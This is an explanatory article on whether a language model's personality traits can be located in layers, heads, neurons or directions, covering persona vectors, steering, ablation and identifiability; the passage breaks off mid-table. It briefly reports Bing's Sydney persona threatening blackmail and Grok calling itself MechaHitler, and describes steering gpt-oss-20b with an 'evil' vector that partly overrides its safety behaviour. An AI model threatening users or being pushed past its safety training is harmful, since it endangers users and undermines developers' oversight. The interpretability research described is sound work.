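# Can a language model's personality be localized to specific internal components?

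## What it would mean for a trait to have a location

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers use "personality" to mean the tendencies that stay recognisable in that text across conversations, such as how warm the replies are, how readily they flatter, and whether they admit ignorance. These tendencies come from training, first on a huge body of text and then on examples and feedback meant to produce a helpful assistant, rather than from rules written by engineers. They can also shift in ways the developer never wanted. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) cites two cases: Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 took on an alter ego called Sydney that declared love for users and threatened blackmail, and xAI's Grok, which for a short time sometimes called itself MechaHitler.

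A trait is a single disposition, such as honesty, warmth or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). A persona is a character made up of many traits, and the Assistant is the persona that a chat model plays by default. The question is whether a trait depends on particular parts of the network. If warmth depended on only a few parts, a developer could strengthen or weaken those parts and leave the rest of the model alone. That wouldn't be possible if warmth depended a little on every part, but a trait spread that widely might still be easy to change as a whole.

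### Putting a number on a trait

Researchers need a way to measure how sycophantic a reply is before they can look for sycophancy inside a network. One method is to have a second language model, the judge, score the reply. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) give the judge a description of the trait, the question and the reply, and ask for a score from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly present). They then average the whole numbers from 0 to 100 among the judge's twenty most likely next tokens, weighted by probability, rather than using only the number it prints. For example, if the judge splits its probability equally between 70 and 80, the score is 75.

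The same judge separately rates coherence, or whether the reply still makes sense. It gives 0 to text that is not valid English, 50 to rambling, and 100 to a reply that clearly follows the question, even if the answer is wrong or nasty. The second score matters because a researcher who forces a trait too hard may get gibberish that can still look enthusiastic. Izawa and colleagues also checked the judge against three human raters, but they used pairs of replies chosen to have very different scores (one above 80, the other between 10 and 30), so the check gives little evidence about whether a 65 really differs from a 55.

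Questionnaires are the older instrument. They usually measure the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) treats these traits as constructs, which nobody observes directly and which researchers define by the procedure that measures them. The model rates itself on statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, 2026). *FATE-5* (2026) points out that the procedure matters a good deal, and one answer to one wording is weak evidence. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues therefore collected 27 answers to every item, using three system prompts (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation), three settings for how random the output is, and three runs of each combination.

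A researcher can also measure a trait by the model's choices instead of its self-description. Han and colleagues adapted several tasks from psychology to do this. For risk-taking, the model decides how many of 32 cards to flip when good cards add points and bad ones subtract them. For sycophancy, it answers a moral dilemma alone, then answers again after seeing a user's contrary opinion, and is scored on whether it switches. For honesty, it answers factual questions and rates its confidence when it answers and again on review. This last task measures whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, which is narrower than whether it lies.

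These methods may not agree. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that Big Five items deliberately leave out context, and that even in people, such broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about 0.20. A part of the network that shifts questionnaire answers may therefore have no effect on behaviour, and any claim about where honesty is located applies only to honesty as measured in a particular way.

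### Inside one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through all the layers as the residual stream. When researchers say that a part of the network "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, they mean that the part takes the vector as input and adds another vector to it.

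Call the stream on entry to a layer h. Leaving out a step that rescales the numbers, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the layer as two additions:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h)$$

$$h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The first addition comes from the attention heads, which move information between tokens. For the current token, a head computes how relevant each token so far is, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and writes the weighted average of information from those positions to the stream. Attn(h) is the sum of what all the heads write. A head might, for instance, carry the effect of "be kind to the user" from the system prompt to the position where the model is generating the reply.

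The second addition comes from the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which handles each token on its own. It consists of neurons, typically about four times as many as the stream has numbers (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, which in the original transformer turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by that activation.

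The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier heads and neurons. A researcher can therefore search for a trait's location by removing one component's contribution and running the rest of the model. The search is hard because later layers receive only the total.

The literature proposes six kinds of site for a trait:

- **A layer**, meaning everything that one pair of additions does.
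- **An attention head** within a layer.
- **A neuron** in an MLP block.
- **A direction**: a vector in the space of activations along which the trait rises and falls. Activations are the numbers that the model computes while it processes a text.
- **A learned feature**: one of many directions that a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, finds by learning to rebuild activations from a few active parts at a time.
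- **A subset of the weights**, the fixed numbers that training sets and that stay the same whatever text comes in.

Layers, heads and neurons are part of a model's architecture, but researchers have to extract directions and features. A different method or set of examples may produce different ones.

### One direction, many neurons

Much of the argument over whether personality is localized turns on the difference between a direction and a part. A toy MLP block with four neurons is enough to show it. Suppose these are its activations during a neutral reply and a warm one:

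| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Warm reply | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Difference | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The bottom row is the trait direction. In practice, researchers average over many replies before subtracting, a method called difference-in-means. Scaled to length one, the direction is v = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). We measure warmth in any set of activations by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of v and adding the results. The neutral reply gives 0.5 and the warm reply 2.5. This single number captures the whole change, even though every neuron contributes equally to it.

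Now suppose humour has the direction w = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5). It uses the same four neurons as warmth, but it is at a right angle to v, and both replies have a humour reading of exactly 1.0. Switching off neuron 1 to remove warmth only shrinks the warmth gap between the warm and neutral replies from 2.0 to 1.5, and it lowers the warm reply's humour reading from 1.0 to 0. Subtracting the warm reply's component along v instead changes its activations to (0.75, 1.75, 0.25, 0.75), which brings its warmth reading to 0 and leaves its humour reading at 1.0.

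So how localized warmth is in this block depends on whether the unit is a direction or a neuron. Warmth occupies a single direction, but that direction is spread equally across four thousand neurons, so switching off one neuron would remove a four-thousandth of the gap. A trait located in one neuron would be a special case, a direction with a single non-zero entry, such as (0, 0, 1, 0).

Individual neurons are natural units in an MLP block because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Barez and colleagues note that no operation in the residual stream picks out individual coordinates in this way, so a direction there can point anywhere and a single coordinate means little. For a direction in the stream, it is useful to ask which heads and neurons write along it, and in which layers. Finding warmth in the stream at layer 20 does not show which components wrote it, because the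 stream may have carried it up from layer 5.

An older reason to distrust single neurons is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposes that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains that if features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own. Some neurons must therefore respond to several unrelated things, though researchers still dispute how many do so in real language models.

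### Five tests

"The trait is located here" can mean several things, and each needs its own experiment.

A site is *readable* if its activations reveal whether the trait is present. To test this, a researcher uses a probe, which is a simple classifier or a projection like the one onto v, and which changes nothing in the model. The researcher fits the probe on activations from warm and cold replies, tests it on new replies, and compares it with a probe fitted on random vectors. A good result shows only that the information is present. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which activations at some layer accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. The layer need not cause the refusal, because earlier layers may encode something else that drives both the activations and the refusal.

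To find out whether a site is *sufficient*, the researcher has to act on it. The standard way is steering: while the model generates text, add a multiple of the direction to the activations,

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

and have the judge score the replies at several strengths α, with coherence alongside and a random direction for comparison. (With a head or a neuron, one boosts its output instead.) Steering that works gives real causal evidence, but Joshi and colleagues would let it support only a modest claim, that intervening here changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. Ten other sites might do as well. The push may also exploit a route that the model never takes when left alone. Barez and colleagues use "sufficient" in a stricter sense, in which one replaces the activity of everything outside the site with reference values and measures how much of the behaviour survives.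 From here on the word has the weaker sense, that acting on the site can produce the trait.

Ablation runs the other way. The researcher removes the site's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average value, or in the case of a direction by subtracting the component along it as in the toy block. If the trait disappears, the site is *necessary*. Barez and colleagues score this as

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{trait score after removal}}{\text{trait score before}}$$

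so a fall from 80 to 20 gives 0.75. They ask for a comparison with random components of the same number, since a network may get worse at anything when it loses enough parts. Even a high score does not show that the trait originates at the site, which may only pass along what other parts computed. A low score is hard to interpret too. Transformers often hold the same information in several places, and a backup can hide the loss of a part that the model does normally use.

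A site might pass all of these tests and still not be specific to warmth, because the same intervention also changes humour, flattery and arithmetic. The site is *selective* if the effect falls mainly on the target trait. One measure of selectivity divides the size of the effect on the target by the summed sizes of all the effects, including the one on the target, so a perfect score is 1. The score depends on which other behaviours researchers measure, so a site can appear selective because nobody tested a behaviour that the intervention disrupts.

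Last, a site is *stable* if the results hold when irrelevant details change. To test this, researchers repeat the earlier experiments with paraphrased questions, other topics, longer conversations, or a direction found from a different sample of replies. They can't test every context, so stability is always relative to the ones tried. The site doesn't have to be the same in every model. Warmth could be localized in two models even if its fixed place differs between them.

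The strongest claim that a trait has a location requires all five properties. Many practical aims require fewer. For example, detecting when a model turns sycophantic requires only a site that is readable and stable.

A component can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team suspects one attention head, W, of carrying warmth. A probe on its output distinguishes warm replies from cold ones 94% of the time. Boosting the head along its warmth direction raises the judge's warmth score from 40 to 75, while coherence stays at 90. But deleting W from a model whose replies score 80 lowers the score only to 78, a necessity of 0.025, which is no more than deleting a random head achieves. The boost also raises sycophancy by 30 points and humour by 25, alongside the 35-point rise in warmth, so its selectivity is 35/90, or about 0.39. It stops working when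 the team switches from recipes and travel tips to medical questions.

Head W is readable and sufficient but fails every other test. This could happen if it is one of perhaps a dozen heads that write friendly phrasing into the stream. Amplifying it enough fills the replies with exclamation marks and compliments, which the judge scores as warmth, but removing it leaves the other eleven heads in place. A developer could therefore use head W to make answers about recipes cheerier, but deleting it to make the model cooler would have almost no effect.

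## Directions for single traits

Researchers looking for a trait inside a language model usually look for a direction in its residual stream. The standard method comes from *Persona vectors*, in which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extracted directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Many later papers reuse this method, which requires only a written description of the trait and access to the model's activations, with no training.

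### From a description to a vector

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the recipe to Big Five traits. A large language model turns a trait description into five pairs of system prompts, forty questions and a scoring rubric for the judge. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. For warmth, an invented pair might be "be affectionate and encouraging" and "be detached and formal", and a question might ask how to tell a flatmate that you are moving out.

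Researchers use twenty of the questions for extraction and keep the other twenty for testing. The model answers each extraction question under all ten prompts, which gives 200 replies, half with the trait and half without. Both halves answer the same questions, so the effects of topic mostly cancel when researchers subtract one half from the other.

Models don't always display the requested trait, so some teams filter the replies. *Persona Matters* (2026), which applies the method to short school answers, keeps only replies that the judge scores at least 50 out of 100 on both the trait and coherence. If a model always refuses to display a trait, no replies remain to average.

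For each remaining reply x, the researcher averages the residual stream at layer ℓ over all the tokens of the reply, which gives one vector h_ℓ(x). If D⁺ is the set of replies with the trait and D⁻ the set without it, the trait direction is the difference between the two means:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h_\ell(x)$$

This gives one vector per layer, and the researcher has to choose which layer to use. According to Izawa and colleagues, Chen's team tried every fourth layer and kept the one where steering worked best. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer open model from Alibaba, that was layer 20 for most traits. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway through the model.

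To read the trait in a new reply, the researcher projects its average activation onto the direction:

$$s(h) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

To steer, the researcher adds αv to the stream at that layer while the model generates text. If v keeps its original length, setting α to 1 adds the full average difference between replies with the trait and replies without it.

A stream of three numbers is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a warm reply has two tokens, with activations (5, 0, 2) and (3, 2, 4), so that it averages (4, 1, 3). A second warm reply averages (2, 1, 5), and two cold replies average (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 3). The warm mean is (3, 1, 4), the cold mean is (1, 2, 2), and

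$$v = (3,1,4) - (1,2,2) = (2,-1,2)$$

which has length 3. A new reply with average activation (2, 2, 2) gives a reading of (4 − 2 + 4)/3 = 2. The cold mean reads 1.33 and the warm mean 4.33, so the new reply is on the cool side. Steering with α = 0.5 changes its activation to (3, 1.5, 3) and raises the reading to 3.5.

The reading is guaranteed to rise because the researcher has just added what the projection measures. Only an experiment can show whether the text becomes warmer, because that depends on what the later layers do with the change.

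### What steering does

Feng and colleagues extracted ten vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of the Big Five dimensions, and had a judge score the steered replies to the held-back questions. These are some of their average trait scores:

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |
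| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

For most traits, the score rises steadily with α. Calm and dependable start too close to the maximum to rise much, although subtracting the vector does lower them. Self-interest starts well below the maximum but barely rises. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training. That may be right, but developers presumably don't train for carelessness either, and the careless vector raises its trait's score from 2.8 to 83.8 at α = 1. Perhaps the model wrote too few convincingly selfish replies to produce a good vector.

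There is some evidence that a model can have a working direction for a trait even when attempts to extract it from that model fail. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but the model refused to write the positive examples whenever the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt. They then extracted the vector from a publicly available variant, which its maker had fine-tuned to put finishing a task ahead of honesty or consent, and added it to the original model. The evil score peaked at about 62, with a standard deviation of 44. A spread that wide means most replies scored near one end of the scale or the other, so the vector usually either worked completely or failed completely. In the failures that Zeng and colleagues inspected, the model began to reason towards something harmful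 and then returned to its safety policy.

The same study covers 53 traits in two models, with α up to 2.5. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points from it. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10. They count 28 steerable traits in Qwen3-8B, 24 natural ones and one that is neither. In gpt-oss-20b, they count 29 natural traits and 18 steerable ones. Steering had the largest effects on exaggerated or unwelcome styles such as hyperbole, impoliteness and sycophancy, while empathy, patience and collaboration barely changed.

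The default traits of an assistant may still depend on a direction. A score that starts above 70 can't rise by more than 30, and Zeng and colleagues did not sweep negative coefficients, where dependable and calm moved in the PERSONA results. They also acknowledge that they ran no comparison with random vectors of the same length, so some of the gain on a trait like hallucination might come from disturbing the model in any direction.

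Steering also does not always outperform a simple prompt. In Feng and colleagues' tests on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions per Big Five trait, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (an open model from Meta) averaged 9.60 with steering vectors, 9.61 with fine-tuning, and 8.39 with a prompt containing one adjective. Nearly all of the prompt's shortfall came from neuroticism and openness, and it scored slightly higher than the vectors on agreeableness and extraversion.

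### Words and decisions

All of these scores come from a judge that reads text, but a model can sound generous without giving anything away. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, therefore had Qwen2.5-7B play games from experimental economics while they steered it at layer 20. In the Dictator Game, the model receives $100 and decides how much to give another player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector at a coefficient of 3. The reasons it gave also changed, with "kind" rising from 0.02 to 1.1 appearances per reply and "utility" falling from 0.2 to 0.02.

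This is better evidence of sufficiency than a judge's score, because the model's choice changed along with its tone. However, it holds in only one direction. Negative coefficients down to −2 made the model slightly less generous, but beyond that its offers in two of the games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have its own direction rather than being the reverse of altruism. Subtraction can also push the reading past the point where the trait is gone. In the three-number example, α = −1 takes the new reply's reading from 2 to −1, below both cold replies. There is no reason to expect sensible behaviour that far from what the model normally produces.

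Forgiveness was tested in a version of the Trust Game where the other player has already betrayed the model, which must decide how much money to risk on that player again. As the coefficient rose, the judge rated the replies as more forgiving, but the model's choices became less forgiving. At high coefficients, it wrote about rebuilding confidence and proposed a cautious sum of around $30. Altruism showed a smaller mismatch in a game about paying compensation, where the judge's rating tripled between coefficients of 0 and 5 but the payment rose by only half.

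So the forgiveness vector may be a direction for talking about forgiveness rather than for forgiveness itself. That would not be surprising, because the extraction step uses a judge's rating of each reply to decide which examples count as forgiving.

### Good readings and unreliable steering

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, got a much weaker steering result from directions that read personality well. They began with numbers instead of opposed prompts. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, filled in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, from Tony Soprano to Hermione Granger, and explained its answers. The answers gave every character five trait scores. Frising and Balcells then put the explanations into the system prompt as a self-description, asked the model ten general questions, and recorded its activations.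 For each trait and layer they fitted a linear regression,

$$s = w \cdot a + b$$

where a is the average activation for characters with trait score s. The fitted weights w are the trait direction.

One test of whether these directions had picked up more than the questionnaire was to prompt the model with adjectives that psychologists associate with high or low levels of each trait. The readings cleanly separated the high adjectives from the low ones, especially in the middle and late layers. However, the adjective was in the prompt, and the readings were taken at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. They show that the model has encoded what sort of character to play, but not how it will then behave.

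To test steering, they gave the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asked it to choose the five that suited it best. With one version of the extraversion direction, the choices moved in steps from introverted to extraverted as α increased. Two other versions, including one fitted to the last token of the prompt, did not steer reliably. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the model chose the extraverted statements at every value of α, even with the version that had worked. They saw little effect on open-ended answers, although they judged this by reading the answers and did not score them.

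Frising and Balcells got much worse results than PERSONA, possibly because they applied their vector differently. They added it in every layer, but only at the last token of the input. The persona-vector method adds it at one layer for every token of the reply, so it keeps acting throughout the text. This difference could by itself explain the weak effect on long answers.

Their directions also come from regression, which finds the best predictor of a trait, but steering along that predictor may not be a good way to change the trait. Suppose one number in the stream equals warmth plus some noise, and a second equals the same noise alone. Regression gives w = (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves pure warmth. Difference-in-means gives (1, 0), because only the first number differs on average between warm and cold replies. Both directions are useful for measuring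 warmth, but steering along w also lowers the second number, which has nothing to do with warmth.

The result with the character description holds under either explanation. Pushing against the extraversion direction did not stop a description in the prompt from producing an extraverted choice. The direction was sufficient to change the choice when the prompt left it open, but there is no sign that it was necessary for an extraverted one.

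### Is there only one such vector?

Suppose that steering works, and that adding the vector v reliably makes replies warmer. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour can never justify calling v *the* warmth direction, because infinitely many other vectors have the same effect.

Their proof concerns the logits, which are the scores that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary before turning them into probabilities. Call the logits o. For a small push, the change in the logits is roughly linear:

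$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

J is the Jacobian, a table of slopes with one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the d numbers in the stream. Each entry gives the rate at which one logit changes as one number in the stream changes. Now suppose that some non-zero vector v₀ has no effect on any logit, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then for any number β,

$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv + \beta J v_0 = Jv$$

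and v + βv₀ steers exactly as v does. The vectors with no effect make up the null space of J, whose dimension is d − rank(J). Whenever the rank is less than d, there are infinitely many vectors that point in different directions and do the same thing. Collecting more prompts won't help if all their Jacobians have the same null space.

The three-number example can be extended to a vocabulary of four tokens. Let

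$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The third column is all zeros, so the third number in the stream never affects the output. The warmth vector v = (2, −1, 2) and the vector v′ = (2, −1, −2) therefore both change the logits by (2, −1, 1, 3). No steering experiment could distinguish them, even though they are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

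Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether different vectors can have the same effect on a trait, using vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added a random perpendicular vector to each trait vector, steered with the sum, and compared the trait scores with those from the original vector alone. The mean differences were about 0.12 and 0.13 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation; 0.2 conventionally counts as small. Vectors they extracted for the same traits by different methods had cosines between −0.54 and +0.32. They conclude that a vector's effect on behaviour does not establish that the trait is tied to that direction.

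### Testing the orthogonal test

A gap of 0.12 between v and v + v⊥ is evidence that they are equivalent only if v itself has a large effect, since two vectors with no effect would also look equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shifted behaviour in the intended direction. Steering with v also moved the next-token logits by a distance of 44 to 113 in Qwen, depending on the trait, and 88 to 206 in Llama, which confirms that the vectors had an effect.

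But a change in the logits does not show that the trait changed. In Qwen, adding the random vector v⊥ moved the logits by 41 to 118, about as far as v had. The 0.12 change in the trait from v⊥ is meaningful only relative to the difference between replies steered with v and unsteered replies, for the same trait at the same strength. If that difference is 2, then 0.12 is negligible, but if it is 0.2, the random vector changed the trait by more than half as much as v did.

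The logit distances also count against the claim of equivalence. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent when they give identical outputs for every prompt and strength, and v and v + v⊥ don't. They note that the logit distance between the two is only 47 to 73% of the distance between v and a random vector of the same length. But this comparison is uneven, because going from v to v + v⊥ only adds a vector, while going from v to a random vector also removes v. If each of two unrelated vectors moves the logits by one unit, the first distance is 1 and the second is √2, for a ratio of 0.71, close to Qwen's five ratios of 0.67 to 0.73.

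A more basic weakness of the orthogonal test is that a small gap can't distinguish a trait that is localized to a single direction from one that isn't. Suppose the warmth of a reply depended only on its reading along one direction, v. Adding a vector at a right angle to v would leave that reading unchanged. In the example, (1, 2, 0) is at a right angle to (2, −1, 2), and adding it to an activation changes the warmth reading by (2 − 2 + 0)/3 = 0. The sum v + v⊥ would therefore steer exactly as well as v, so we would expect a small gap even if the trait were perfectly localized.

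Not all the gaps were small. When Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the comparison across different kinds of prompt, truthfulness and agreeableness, the two of the five traits closest to honesty and warmth, reached a d of about 0.7 on prompts like those used for extraction. They attribute the larger gaps to noisier classifiers for these two traits. But d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so extra noise would normally make it smaller.

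### Must there be a null space?

The algebra is sound, but the proof assumes that J has a null space. A matrix with more columns than rows must have one, for the same reason that two equations can't determine three unknowns. Venkatesh and Kurapath illustrate their argument with a matrix of this shape, using two outputs and a stream of three numbers. The Jacobian of a real model has far more rows than columns, roughly 50,000 to 4,000. Such a matrix has a null space only if some combination of its columns cancels exactly, as in the example above, where one column is zero.

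The architecture gives no general reason to expect such a cancellation. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) writes the Jacobian of a single layer as

$$J_\ell = I + \frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial h_\ell}$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and f is what the layer adds to the stream. This is a square matrix, d by d. For a direction to vanish, the layer's own contribution has to cancel it precisely. There is one real exception. The step that rescales the stream just before the logits discards its overall length, so a small push that only lengthens or shortens the final stream has no effect. The push that does this is different for every text, however, so no fixed vector can play the part of v₀.

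Venkatesh and Kurapath support their claim of a large null space by counting the directions that matter, which number 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen. They obtained these counts from the variation in activations across 200 prompts, not from J. With one activation per prompt, 200 points can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would have looked unused regardless of how the model works.

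How much activations vary along a direction is a poor guide to how strongly that direction affects the output. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that a direction with a strong average effect on the output can account for an arbitrarily small or arbitrarily large share of the variance in activations. Venkatesh and Kurapath list this gap between variation and influence among their limitations, and say they have not checked whether the unused directions coincide with the null space of J.

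Ostrow and colleagues computed actual Jacobians, from a middle layer to the last, in four open models. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches or shrinks perpendicular directions, and a null direction has a singular value of exactly zero. The largest singular values of the average Jacobian differed from those of the Jacobians for individual contexts. Averaging suppresses directions whose effects vary from text to text, so a direction that looks weak on average may still matter in a particular reply. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) ranks the directions in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, by the singular values of such an average. It calls directions above a cut-off chosen by the researcher "live" and the rest quiet. Quiet directions may have very small singular values without being null. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) examines a related matrix,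 from a model's input embeddings to its output, and finds that a few directions are enough to approximate the whole computation.

A weaker version of the argument therefore still holds. If the zero in the third row of the example matrix is changed to 0.01, the matrix no longer has a null space. The effects of v and v′ then differ, but only in the third logit, which changes by 1.02 in one case and 0.98 in the other. In general, changing v by δ along a direction with singular value σ changes the logits by σδ. Behaviour therefore determines the components of v along directions with large singular values quite precisely, but only loosely constrains the rest.

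### Which part stays fixed

Even with a true null space, not every vector would work. In Venkatesh and Kurapath's derivation, the output depends only on the part of v at a right angle to the null space. In the first version of the example, that part is (2, −1, 0), and both v and v′ contain it. Every vector with the same effect on the logits as v is the sum of this part and an addition that has no effect. A difference of means is likely to include such an addition, because it reflects everything that differs between warm and cold replies, including differences that the later layers ignore.

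The addition can still be useful for reading the trait. In the example, the warm and cold means are 3 units apart along v but only a third of a unit apart along v′, so v is a far better probe, although the two steer identically. Monitoring and steering the same trait may therefore work best with different vectors.

Trait scores constrain a steering vector much less than logits do. A judge reduces a whole reply to one number, and a reply can gain 20 points of warmth from endearments or from a thoughtful question about how the user is coping. Two vectors could get the same score in these different ways, with nothing in common in their effective parts. This would be true even if J had no null space, and it is a stronger reason to doubt that steering can identify a unique warmth direction.

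The argument predicts that vectors with low cosines can steer equally well, but the low cosines in the comparison of extraction methods may not be evidence for it. One of the alternative methods was principal component analysis, which picks out the direction of greatest variation. Frising and Balcells found that such directions were nearly perpendicular to their trait directions and failed to steer reliably. A low cosine with a principal component may therefore mean only that the component isn't a trait vector. The negative cosines are no more informative on their own, because a principal component is an axis and can point either way.

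Different steering vectors may also work in the same way. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traced how vectors for refusing requests affect the later layers, and found that vectors from different methods acted through functionally similar pathways containing about 10% of the connections between the model's components. Refusal is a narrower behaviour than warmth or honesty, but the result suggests that similarities between steering vectors for a behaviour may be easier to see in the components they affect than in the vectors themselves.

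### What a direction at one layer locates

In the contexts tested, a trait direction at layer 20 is a shift in the residual stream that accompanies the trait, and adding this shift is often enough to produce the trait. The direction may be all that is needed to monitor or adjust a model, but it does not identify the attention heads and neurons that write the shift.

The layer that works best is weak evidence of where a trait arises. Zeng and colleagues tried five layers per model, and the best was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Frising and Balcells saw no systematic difference between layers. A layer could also work best for reasons unrelated to the trait's origin, since later layers may overwrite steering applied too early, and steering applied too late leaves few layers to act on it.

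Negative steering also does not show that the trait depends on the direction. It subtracts the same amount from every reply, however much of the trait is there, whereas ablation removes exactly the component that is present. Before ablating v or tracing which heads write it, a team would want to check whether another set of prompts would produce the same v, and whether the vector for warmth is separate from the one for sycophancy.

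## Whether trait directions are separate and stable

Trait directions do noticeably worse on tests of selectivity and stability than on tests of steering one trait in one context. A warmth vector, for example, is a poor way to control warmth if it also makes the model flatter people, or if it stops working when the system prompt specifies a gruff character.

### How much the directions overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the cosine between two directions, which is negative if they point away from each other. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.3 is a large overlap.

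Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, measured these cosines for the Big Five. Using a dataset of replies labelled high or low on each trait, they took the difference in means at every layer and averaged these differences across layers, giving more weight to layers that separated high from low well.

| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
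|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.334 | 0.246 | −0.554 | 0.373 |
| Conscientiousness | | 0.036 | −0.411 | 0.334 |
| Extraversion | | | −0.456 | 0.682 |
| Neuroticism | | | | −0.479 |

Only the vectors for conscientiousness and extraversion are nearly perpendicular to each other. The neuroticism vector points away from the other four, which all point partly in the same direction. We would expect this pattern if every vector had a component along one shared axis, running roughly from distressed and unpleasant to pleasant and capable.

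The same study found that three principal components account for 93 to 96% of the variation among the five vectors in four models. This is less compression than it sounds, because five vectors can vary around their mean in only four directions. Three components would account for 75% even if the vectors were all perpendicular and equally long.

If two trait directions of length one overlap, a push of size α along one changes the reading along the other by α times their cosine. For example, suppose agreeableness is a = (1, 0) and neuroticism is n = (−0.554, 0.833), which have a cosine of −0.554. Adding 3a to the residual stream raises the agreeableness reading by 3 and lowers the neuroticism reading by 3 × 0.554 = 1.66.

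To avoid changing neuroticism, a researcher can subtract the part of the agreeableness direction a that lies along the neuroticism direction n. Rescaled to length one, the result is a′ = (0.833, 0.554), which is perpendicular to n. Adding 3a′ doesn't change the neuroticism reading, but it raises agreeableness by only 2.5. Raising it by the full 3 takes a 20% larger push, and larger pushes tend to make the model's output less coherent.

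### Making the directions perpendicular

When Bhandari and colleagues forced all five trait directions to be perpendicular, steering became much weaker, so they separated only the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They suspect the traits share structure that the model needs to write coherently.

In a follow-up, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), three of the same researchers, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, tested six versions of the vectors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, from the originals to a fully perpendicular set. Each time they steered one trait, a judge rated all five from 1 to 5. The table shows the difference in ratings between steering up and steering down in Llama, for the target trait and for the other trait that changed most.

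| Trait steered | Target, original | Largest side effect, original | Target, perpendicular | Largest side effect, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
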